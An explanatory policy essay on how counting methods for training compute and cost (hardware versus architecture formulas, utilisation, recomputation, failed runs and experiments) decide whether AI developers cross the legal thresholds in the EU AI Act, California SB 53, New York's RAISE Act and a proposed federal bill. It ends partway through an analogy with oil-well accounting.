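# How accounting conventions shape compute and cost thresholds in AI regulation

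## Which AI laws use compute or cost thresholds

A compute or cost threshold is an amount above which a legal duty applies to an AI model or its developer. Some thresholds are set in arithmetic operations, others in training cost or company revenue. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have such thresholds in their laws. Developers above a threshold have duties that smaller firms don't, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents to a regulator. Developers usually measure their own compute and costs, so their counting methods can affect whether these duties apply.

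### What happens in a training run

The AI models that these laws cover consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The computer feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in its output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats with the next batch. A training run is this whole process from start to finish.

Developers of large language models usually train them in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Its average prediction error is called its loss, so lower is better. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. In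 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

In 2024, the later stages of training took little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts fine-tuning at usually around 1% of the operations spent on pre-training. These stages can still add a lot to a model's abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pre-training losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a general index of capability, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Kaplan uses this comparison to argue that pre-training loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning.

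The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications and additions at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), and Google designs its own, called TPUs. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100, an older model, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at peak speed. Real runs fall well short of the peak because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation.

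A hypothetical run uses 50,000 accelerators in the class of Nvidia's H100, each with a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, for 60 days at 40% utilisation.

- Accelerator-hours: 50,000 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 72 million.
- Operations: 72 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 990 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 1.03 × 10^26.
- Cost at an assumed rent of $2 per accelerator-hour: $144 million.

That puts the run about 3% above 10^26 operations, the figure that American legislators have mostly chosen.

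### Why lawmakers use compute and cost

Legislators worry about what a model could do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks by itself. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and testing a finished one is much harder than counting the operations used to train it.

A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without disclosing the developer's methods. Researchers have also found relationships, called scaling laws, between the number of operations used to train a model and its loss, and models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is the best available first filter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, also treats compute as a useful proxy for capability because it correlates with benchmark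 scores.

The cost of compute is roughly proportional to the amount used, so a high compute threshold also exempts universities and small firms. Some legislators wanted a more direct test of a developer's means. A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the state's SB 53 bill to avoid over-burdening smaller startups. The sponsors later raised it to $500 million to meet objections, according to an Assembly analysis. The $500 million figure therefore came from negotiation, and I know of no risk estimate behind it.

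Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk and would use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that fixed thresholds may soon become obsolete. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so more and more models exceed a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Developers also learn to get more out of each operation, so strong models can fall below a threshold they would once have exceeded. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has argued since June that federal duties should start at 10^25 operations (Quartz,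 2026).

These trends change how much the method of measurement matters. In 2024 Heim and Koessler noted that no standard method existed, but they did not consider the details critical because training runs were growing so fast. They are right about developers whose runs are quickly passing the threshold. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 20% disagreement about the count shifts the crossing date by only about seven weeks. But Kaplan also thinks, as 机器之心 reported, that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. Many Claude models are so far below that figure that no counting rule would put them above it. For a developer whose runs stay just under the threshold, though, a 20% disagreement determines whether the law applies to each new model.

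### The rules and their numbers

A compute threshold is based on the number of operations that went into one model, a cost threshold on the price of those operations, and a size threshold on the company's revenue or total spending on AI. The American laws use compute to determine which developers are covered and size to determine which of them have heavier duties.

| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Model's compute (operations) | Model's cost | Developer's size |
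|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Above 10^25 for presumed systemic risk; 10^23 as indicative mark of a general-purpose model | None | None |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 | None | Revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | None; $100 million before the amendment | Revenue above $500 million |
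| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Federal bill, introduced July 2026 | Above 10^26 | None | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; upper tier $5 billion and $10 billion |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Above 10^26; for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 | Above $100 million; for fine-tuning, $10 million | None |

The EU has the lowest thresholds. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, contrasts this power with the higher and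 more mechanical American thresholds. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a lower figure, 10^23 operations, which helps developers tell whether a model is general-purpose at all, a status that carries lighter duties, mainly documentation.

Providers that misjudge whether their models meet an EU threshold have risked penalties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package that postponed other parts of the AI Act, left the duties on general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review.

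The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold on its own through a delegated act, and governments have pressed it to do so. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. Later press coverage has not reported a change.

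California and New York now have almost the same test. California's code, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has begun a training run and intends to exceed that number. A developer's duties can therefore depend on how much compute it plans to use. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, it becomes a "large frontier developer" and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

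When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, it defined large developers as those with $100 million in compute costs. In 2026, the legislature replaced that threshold with California's revenue threshold and moved enforcement to January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Unlike California, New York exempts universities doing academic research and gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident.

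Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House in July. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but adds spending on AI to the size test. A young company that has raised billions and sold very little would escape the heavier duties in California, but under the bill $1 billion of spending and $50 million of revenue over three years would be enough to put it in the upper tier. Developers in that tier would also have to be assessed by a licensed outside organisation. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but never lower them, which is odd because the department would have to take algorithmic efficiency into account, and gains in efficiency are the main argument for a lower threshold. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

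South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and its enforcement decree sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for safety duties. Heim and Koessler found that an early draft of a general AI law in China listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI".

The 10^26 figure goes back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to notify the government of models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state bills had adopted the number, including California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). In AGORA's copy, the bill combines 10^26 operations with a cost above $100 million, calculated using average cloud prices. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

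### One run, several figures

Regulators mostly have to trust the developer's figure. In November 2026, civil-society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Verification is difficult when the correct figure is open to argument. Suppose two developers carry out the hypothetical run described above on identical machines. One multiplies by the 40% utilisation in its logs and reports 1.03 × 10^26 operations. The other uses 38%, from a speed test before the run, and reports 9.75 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. Their costs differ too. A developer that rents its chips pays $144 million. One that bought them for $40,000 each, spreads that price over five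 years and adds $0.30 an hour for power and upkeep calculates a cost of about $87 million. A law with a $100 million threshold and no rule on pricing would cover only the developer that rents.

Both developers are honest, but a third that would rather not be covered by the law can calculate all of these figures and report the lowest. Which conventions would lead the first two to the same number and prevent the third from choosing between figures?

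## Counting the operations in a training run

The first two developers in the last section differed by two percentage points in utilisation, which was enough to put one of them below the American threshold. Both calculated their operation counts from their hardware. They could instead have calculated them from the design of the model, and might have got a third answer.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also give the 10^23 mark, describes both methods. Providers may use either, or another method, if in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines concern only the EU's AI Act and aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The arithmetic works for any threshold in operations, and the example run is better compared with the American figure of 10^26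 because it is close to it.

### Two counts of one run

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation. For the example run, this is the calculation from the last section with the 60 days in seconds and the Commission's slightly lower peak speed for an H100:

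50,000 × 5.184 million × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 1.03 × 10^26

A developer that adds chips halfway through applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results.

The architecture method starts from the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it calculates a prediction (the forward pass), and the training software then works back through the same calculations to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which makes six in all:

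C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the model in the example run has 10^12 parameters and is trained on 1.4 × 10^13 tokens, the estimate is 8.4 × 10^25 operations.

The run is about 3% above 10^26 by the hardware method and 16% below it by the architecture method, and the developer followed the Commission's formulas correctly both times.

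California's definition depends partly on what a developer intends, so somebody has to forecast the number of operations before training starts. At that point, the developer knows the size of the model and how much text it plans to use, but it has to guess the utilisation.

### What utilisation means

That guess can be far off. Language-model runs typically reach between 20% and 60% of peak speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Over that range, the example run could total between 5.1 × 10^25 and 1.54 × 10^26 operations, crossing 10^26 at 39.0% of peak speed.

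The Commission assumes 50% utilization in both of its examples of the hardware method, which would put the example run at 1.28 × 10^26. One of the two, Model H, is a language model with 1 billion parameters, yet it comes out at 6.5 × 10^23 operations, more than any of the larger models on the Commission's list. By the architecture formula, it would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other language model listed. Its developer may have used that many, but the 370,000 GPU hours on its model card may also include other work, or the chips may have run far below 50% utilization. A hardware count alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

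There is also more than one way to measure utilisation. Erben and colleagues use model FLOP utilisation, which compares the number of tokens the machines process each second with the most they could process at peak speed, given the model's design. In the example run, the machines process 2.7 million tokens a second, which is 32.8% of peak at six operations per parameter. A developer that puts 32.8% into the hardware formula gets 8.4 × 10^25 operations, exactly the architecture count, because the calculation divides by the peak speed and then multiplies by it again.

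The 40% must therefore come from a different measurement, such as the chips' activity counters, which also count operations that the architecture formula leaves out. The Commission asks for "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" but doesn't specify which kind. Under its rules, one developer could use 32.8% and another 40% for the same run.

### Averaging the two counts

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both. The counts differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some models' counts probably differed by a factor of about two. They describe the hardware count as a natural upper bound, since it usually captures everything the chips do. They also stress that neither method gives the actual number of operations, because drivers, compilers and the chips' instruction sets all affect it.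 This makes the Commission's 30% margin hard to apply, since nobody has an exact total to compare the estimate with.

The study's solution is to require both counts and compare their average with the threshold. The main text proposes the geometric mean, the square root of the two counts multiplied together, which gives 9.3 × 10^25 for the example run. The annex, a draft of practical guidance, instead proposes the harmonic mean, twice the product of the counts divided by their sum, which gives 9.2 × 10^25. When the counts differ, the harmonic mean is always lower than the geometric mean, by about 1% if one count is 1.4 times the other and 6% if it is double.

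Erben and colleagues call the geometric mean a more conservative measurement. It treats the two methods evenly, but for a regulator worried about missing a dangerous model, taking the higher count would be more conservative. Either mean moves the example run from above the threshold to below it. Averaging gives auditors a cross-check, and it also roughly halves what a developer gains by understating one of the counts. For example, cutting the architecture count by 10% lowers the geometric mean by about 5%.

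### Number formats

Chips can store numbers more or less precisely. The FP16 format uses 16 binary digits for each number and FP8 uses eight, and halving the digits typically doubles the speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format, and so does the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, in its 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. Erben and colleagues give one reason for equal counting, which is that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in either format. Equal counting also prevents developers from shrinking their totals by switching to a less precise format.

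A developer can still choose the wrong peak speed. The H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second is for FP16. If the example run used FP8 and the chips reached 40% of their FP8 peak, the count would be about 2.05 × 10^26 operations, but a developer that used the FP16 peak in the formula would report half of that. The Commission's annex doesn't specify which peak to use. Erben and colleagues want developers to use the peak for the format actually used in training. If a chip handles several formats at once, they want the peak for the smallest format, even though this may overstate the total.

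BitNet models replace most multiplications with binary operations that use about 38 times less energy. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the architecture formula could fall to about 0.16 for these models. That would reduce the example run to 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU threshold. But this adjustment weights operations by the energy they use, which is inconsistent with the rule that all operations count equally. If each binary operation counts as one, most of the reduction disappears.

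### Recomputed results

Recomputation probably matters most for the example run. The backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both leave these repeated calculations out of the count. The Forum's reason is that they save memory without making the model more capable.

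The chips still perform them, however, so a developer that measures chip activity will count them. Recomputing the whole forward pass adds two operations to the usual six, an increase of one-third. In the example run, that would add 2.8 × 10^25 operations, and the gap between the two counts is 1.9 × 10^25. Recomputing about two-thirds of the forward pass would therefore explain the whole gap. Subtracting the recomputed operations would then give 8.4 × 10^25 by both methods, which would be the correct count under the Commission's rule.

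Excluding repeated operations is reasonable, since otherwise two laboratories could train the same model on the same text and report different totals depending on how much memory their chips had. But it makes the hardware method harder to use, because chip logs don't show which operations were repeats. The developer has to estimate them from the model's design, and anyone checking the figure needs the same confidential details. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend against excluding particular techniques, because a provider would have to run the excluded work on separate machines to measure it.

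### Which parameters and operations count

The architecture formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many large models are sparse. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few groups of parameters. Erben and colleagues count only the parameters active for each token. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for "some dense" language models. For other models, a provider has to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

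A developer that counted every parameter, instead of only the active ones, could greatly overstate its operations. Suppose the model in the example run has 4 trillion parameters, of which 1 trillion are active for each token. Counting all of them would give 3.4 × 10^26 operations instead of 8.4 × 10^25. The hardware method avoids this problem because idle parameters don't keep the chips busy. It does need an adjustment when specialised chips skip individual parameters set to zero, because those chips have a different peak speed.

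The formula also covers only the large matrix multiplications that make up most of training. Chips also normalise and add up numbers, but these operations are a tiny share of the total. Comparisons between tokens are a bigger omission, because they take more operations as the text gets longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. Only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts, so the gap would probably be wider for a model trained mainly on long documents.

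The European Commission tries to prevent this by limiting the formula to "large" models, which have far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Practically any language model meets that condition. An input of 131,000 tokens would require well over 11,000 parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion, but the formula's result for it is still about 6% too low.

### How much error the rules allow

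The Commission's 30% margin applies to the reported estimate. A provider that reports 10^25 operations is within the margin if the real total is anywhere between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25. A model that took 1.3 × 10^25 operations could therefore escape the presumption of systemic risk with an estimate that meets the Commission's standard of accuracy. The example run is far above the EU threshold, so the margin makes no difference to it. If an American regulator adopted the same margin for a 10^26 threshold, though, a developer with a real total of 1.03 × 10^26 could report anything from 7.9 × 10^25 to 1.46 × 10^26.

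The Commission allows the margin because exact figures can be hard to get, particularly before training ends. Providers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and the estimate must reflect their best judgement. A provider that believes its total is 1.2 × 10^25 operations may not report 9.5 × 10^24. But it would be hard to prove what the provider believed if it had documented a method that gave the lower figure.

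The Frontier Model Forum lets developers use approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring normalisation or the small network that assigns tokens to experts. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out of detailed tracking any operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the authority asks for them. They chose 20% by rounding up the error of about 18% that remained after averaging the two counts. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could then be counted as about 9.6 × 10^25. Even the Forum's 5% could lower the example run from 1.03 × 10^26 to 9.7 × 10^25.

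The Forum's version of the hardware method is stricter than the Commission's, at least on paper. It multiplies chip-days by peak speed with no utilisation factor, which assumes that every chip runs at peak speed the whole time. This gives 2.56 × 10^26 operations for the example run, two and a half times the Commission's count.

| How the developer counts the example run | Operations | Compared with 10^26 |
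|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with no utilisation factor (Frontier Model Forum) | 2.56 × 10^26 | Above |
| Hardware method at the Commission's assumed 50% | 1.28 × 10^26 | Above |
| Hardware method at 40% | 1.03 × 10^26 | Above |
| Hardware method at 38% | 9.7 × 10^25 | Below |
| Geometric mean of the 40% count and the architecture count | 9.3 × 10^25 | Below |
| Harmonic mean of the same two counts | 9.2 × 10^25 | Below |
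| Architecture method | 8.4 × 10^25 | Below |

The Forum's high figure does not bind developers. The Forum suggests the hardware method for initial assessments and calls the architecture formula more precise and often preferable. A developer that gets 2.56 × 10^26 with the hardware method can therefore use the formula and report 8.4 × 10^25, while one whose first figure is already below the threshold has no reason to do the second calculation. Developers can also lower the count by leaving out recomputation, small operations and inactive parameters. Each omission is defensible, but developers have very few reasons to report a higher figure.

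Unlike the Forum, Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation, because it is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal their models' design. Compute providers can also help confirm how many chips a developer used. For a run near the threshold, I think the architecture method gives a more comparable number, because it depends less on the machines and leaves out recomputation automatically. However, outsiders can rarely check it.

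### Whether small differences matter

A disagreement of 20% or 40% over the count looks trivial when the EU and American thresholds are a factor of ten apart. Erben and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They write that even a large overestimate would only turn a run of 2 × 10^25 operations into one of 4 × 10^25, while thresholds differ by factors of ten.

Both of those runs are above the EU threshold, though, so the error would not change the result. The same doubling would move a run of 7 × 10^24 operations into the systemic-risk class. A developer is also subject to the threshold in the law that applies to it, however far its run is from another country's threshold.

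How often this matters depends on how many runs are near a threshold. If runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 27% of those in a tenfold range around the threshold would fall between 0.7 and 1.3 times its value, where the Commission's margin could decide whether a run crosses it. The 1.4-fold gap between the two methods would affect about 15%. The real distribution is probably uneven, and outsiders can't measure it because most laboratories keep their compute figures secret. If the forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is right, even a small share of runs near the threshold could mean dozens of disputed cases by the end of 2028.

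Many models, like the Claude models in the last section, will be far from the 10^26 threshold. As backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic's figure for those models already includes reinforcement learning. A model with a hardware count of 5 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation would stay below 10^26 under every method in the table except the one that omits the utilisation factor.

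A stronger objection is that operations are a poor guide to capability, however carefully they are counted. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had extra training in reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Adding a tenth to the example run's architecture count would bring it to 9.2 × 10^25, so the run would stay below the threshold even if the model became far more capable.

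This is a good argument for using other tests alongside compute, as Heim and Koessler recommend. A counting mistake near the threshold should matter little if regulators have other ways to identify the model. The EU can designate smaller models, but California's definition depends on the count. For a company whose largest training run is the example run, the counting method determines whether it is a frontier developer.

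## Failed runs, restarts and experiments

Every count in the last section covered one successful run. Developers usually train small versions first to find out which settings work, and sometimes a large run fails partway and they start again. Including these earlier runs can more than double the total, whereas the hardware and architecture counts of the example run differ by about a fifth.

### From the final run to the whole research programme

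The narrowest total contains only the final run, which produces the released model. A slightly wider one adds failed attempts at the same model. If the loss suddenly jumps and doesn't recover, the developer goes back to a checkpoint (a copy of the parameters saved earlier in the run) or starts from scratch.

A wider total also includes experiments done to prepare for the run. In scaling tests, researchers train a series of small models to predict how a large one will perform. In ablations, they remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. The widest total adds general research, which may help many later models or none.

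Suppose the developer of the example run had already abandoned one attempt after 20 days on the same 50,000 chips, and had used as many accelerator-hours on experiments as on the final run.

| What the developer counts | Accelerator-hours | Operations | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 72 million | 1.03 × 10^26 | $144 million |
| Plus the abandoned attempt | 96 million | 1.37 × 10^26 | $192 million |
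| Plus scaling tests and ablations | 168 million | 2.40 × 10^26 | $336 million |
| Plus general research, if the final run is a tenth of everything | 720 million | 1.03 × 10^27 | $1.44 billion |

If the developer uses the architecture method, the abandoned attempt's 20 extra days raise the count from 8.4 × 10^25 operations to 1.12 × 10^26, past the American threshold.

The operations column assumes 40% utilisation throughout, which is high for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips sit idle between small runs and while researchers fix bugs. If utilisation during experiments were only 20%, the third total would fall to 1.88 × 10^26 operations. The cost would still be $336 million, because the developer pays for idle chips too.

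### What the rules include

The European Commission's rule is the most detailed. For the 10^25 threshold, a provider should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It can leave out compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training technique. It can also leave out evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, because these diagnose the model without improving it. For the lower mark of 10^23, a provider counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

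The guidelines don't mention abandoned runs, so a provider has to apply the general rule. If it discards the parameters and starts again, the first attempt probably contributed only lessons, and the provider can leave it out. If it goes back to a checkpoint from day 15, the compute from those 15 days (2.6 × 10^25 operations in the example) must count because it shaped the released model. The compute from the five lost days after the checkpoint (8.6 × 10^24 operations) probably doesn't count.

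The exemption for lessons is in tension with another of the Commission's rules. If a provider generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. A developer that trains 100 small models and copies the settings of the best one makes much the same kind of selection, but it counts none of that compute because a person looked at the results and chose the settings.

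That difference may not last. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) mentions tools that automatically train many models while searching for a solution. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), Morrison, Smith and Strubell expect language models that refine training recipes to raise the cost of experiments further. If software chooses the settings and launches the final run, no human has learnt anything from the search, and on a literal reading all of it counts.

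California's law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. It doesn't mention earlier attempts, but they can still matter because the law's test depends on what the developer intends. A developer that planned to use 1.03 × 10^26 operations in the abandoned attempt became a frontier developer when it started that run. Giving up 20 days later probably doesn't change that, although a developer that dropped the whole project could argue that it no longer intends to pass the threshold.

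New York narrowed its definition while the bill was before the legislature. The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) priced the compute "used in training a model". Under that wording, the state could have argued that the abandoned attempt counted. It was less clear whether ablations counted, since each one trains a different, smaller model. The amended text, which the legislature passed, priced only the compute used in "the final training run". The example run costs more than $100 million under either wording. For a developer with an $80 million final run and the same proportion of failures and experiments, the amendment would have cut the counted cost from as much as $187 million to $80 million, and the law would no longer have applied.

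The first bill also based its fines on compute cost. The maximum for a first violation was 5% of what the developer had spent on compute to train its frontier models. In the example, that is $7.2 million if only the final run counts and $16.8 million on the wide total. The amended text replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It didn't narrow the test of 10^26 operations, so the operations test and the cost test in the same definition could cover different runs. New York has since dropped the cost threshold.

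A developer could have exploited the words "final training run" by stopping the example run after 30 days, calling the result a pilot, and starting a "final" run from that checkpoint. The second half would have cost $72 million, which is under the threshold. This would not help in the EU, because the Commission counts the compute used to train any existing parameters that a provider builds into a new model.

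Researchers disagree about whether to count discarded branches and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the final run. They compare what a developer learns from discarded work to what it learns from other people's published research, which no one would count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to count all the compute and money they use on the way to the final system, including on discarded branches, because they fear that developers will otherwise move large parts of their work outside the definition of what counts. They concede that basic research is a grey area and would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society.

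| Rule or proposal | Abandoned attempt | Scaling tests and ablations | Evaluations and red-teaming | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Probably left out, unless its parameters carry over | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| New York, first bill | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Counted |
| New York, as passed (cost only) | Left out | Left out | Left out | Counted if part of the final run |
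| Erben and colleagues | Left out | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Casper and colleagues | Counted | Counted | Left out if done only to reduce risk | Left out if it adds no capability |

### How much the final run leaves out

Assuming that experiments use as much compute as the final run gives a low estimate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, general research and models that OpenAI never released.

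The estimate is uncertain. It relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the final quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8%. OpenAI's budget has also grown, to a commitment of about $50 billion for 2026 by Epoch AI's count, and the split may have changed.

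Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with estimates of what the companies' released models had cost to train:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
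| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The spending figures come from company documents, but the cost of the final runs is estimated from assumed utilisation and rental prices. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

The best measurements come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit American laboratory that publishes its models and records. For Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, Morrison and colleagues count 8.34 million GPU-hours. Final runs used 1.49 million of these, and the other 82.2% went to development, which includes failed runs, ablations and searches for good settings. Development's share was lowest in pre-training, at 68.5%, because the final pre-training runs were so large.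 In the later stages it was more than 91%. These figures exclude 4.9 million hours that the institute used to generate synthetic data on a different type of chip.

The institute's earlier models needed far less preparation. Morrison and colleagues' 2025 study lists 813 development runs, which used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 913 for the final runs. Development used about half as much energy as final training, or a third of the combined total. The 2026 paper describes the same result as about 50% of total compute, which makes the later rise to 82% look smaller than it was. A regulator that asks for a "development share" would have to specify whether it means a share of final training or of the combined total.

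Morrison and colleagues also argue that the gap would widen if measured in operations, because research uses the chips less efficiently. But lower efficiency means fewer operations per GPU-hour of experiments, so experiments would make up a smaller share of operations than of GPU-hours, not a larger one.

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a training total that leaves out experiments. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI reports 2.788 million GPU-hours for the model's full training, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of that. The company says in the same passage that the figure covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also reports that it never had to roll the run back to an earlier point,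 so counting restarts would not change the total.

If DeepSeek-AI's development work was in the same proportion to its final run as Olmo 3's, its total cost would be about $31 million. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the architecture formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Multiplying by Olmo 3's ratio gives 1.8 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Nobody outside the company knows the true ratio, but the calculation shows that counting development work can put a model over the threshold even when its final run is well below it.

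Counting failed runs, restarts and experiments would in practice lower the American threshold of 10^26 operations. At Olmo 3's ratio, a developer would pass it with a final run of only 1.8 × 10^25. A legislature could raise the threshold to compensate, but the right multiplier would differ by company. Based on spending, it would be about 4 for MiniMax and about 10 for OpenAI.

An idle chip costs money but performs no operations. Morrison and colleagues note that Luccioni and colleagues included the electricity the cluster used while idle when they measured the footprint of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. A cost threshold that covers idle time would therefore include spending that a compute threshold for the same runs leaves out.

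### How other fields account for failure

Oil companies have argued about the same question for decades. They often drill several wells for each one that finds oil or gas. A company can capitalise a dry well, recording its cost as an asset and spreading it over later years, or expense it, recording the whole cost at once. Under the full cost method, the company capitalises every well, on the reasoning that it had to drill the dry ones to find the oil. Under the successful efforts method, it capitalises an exploratory well only if the well succeeds.

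Suppose a company drills five exploratory wells at $10 million each. One finds oil, which the company pumps at an even rate for ten years.

| | Full cost | Successful efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Asset after drilling | $50 million | $10 million |
| Expensed at once | Nothing | $40 million |
| Charge in each of the ten years | $5 million | $1 million |
| Total over the ten years | $50 million | $50 million |

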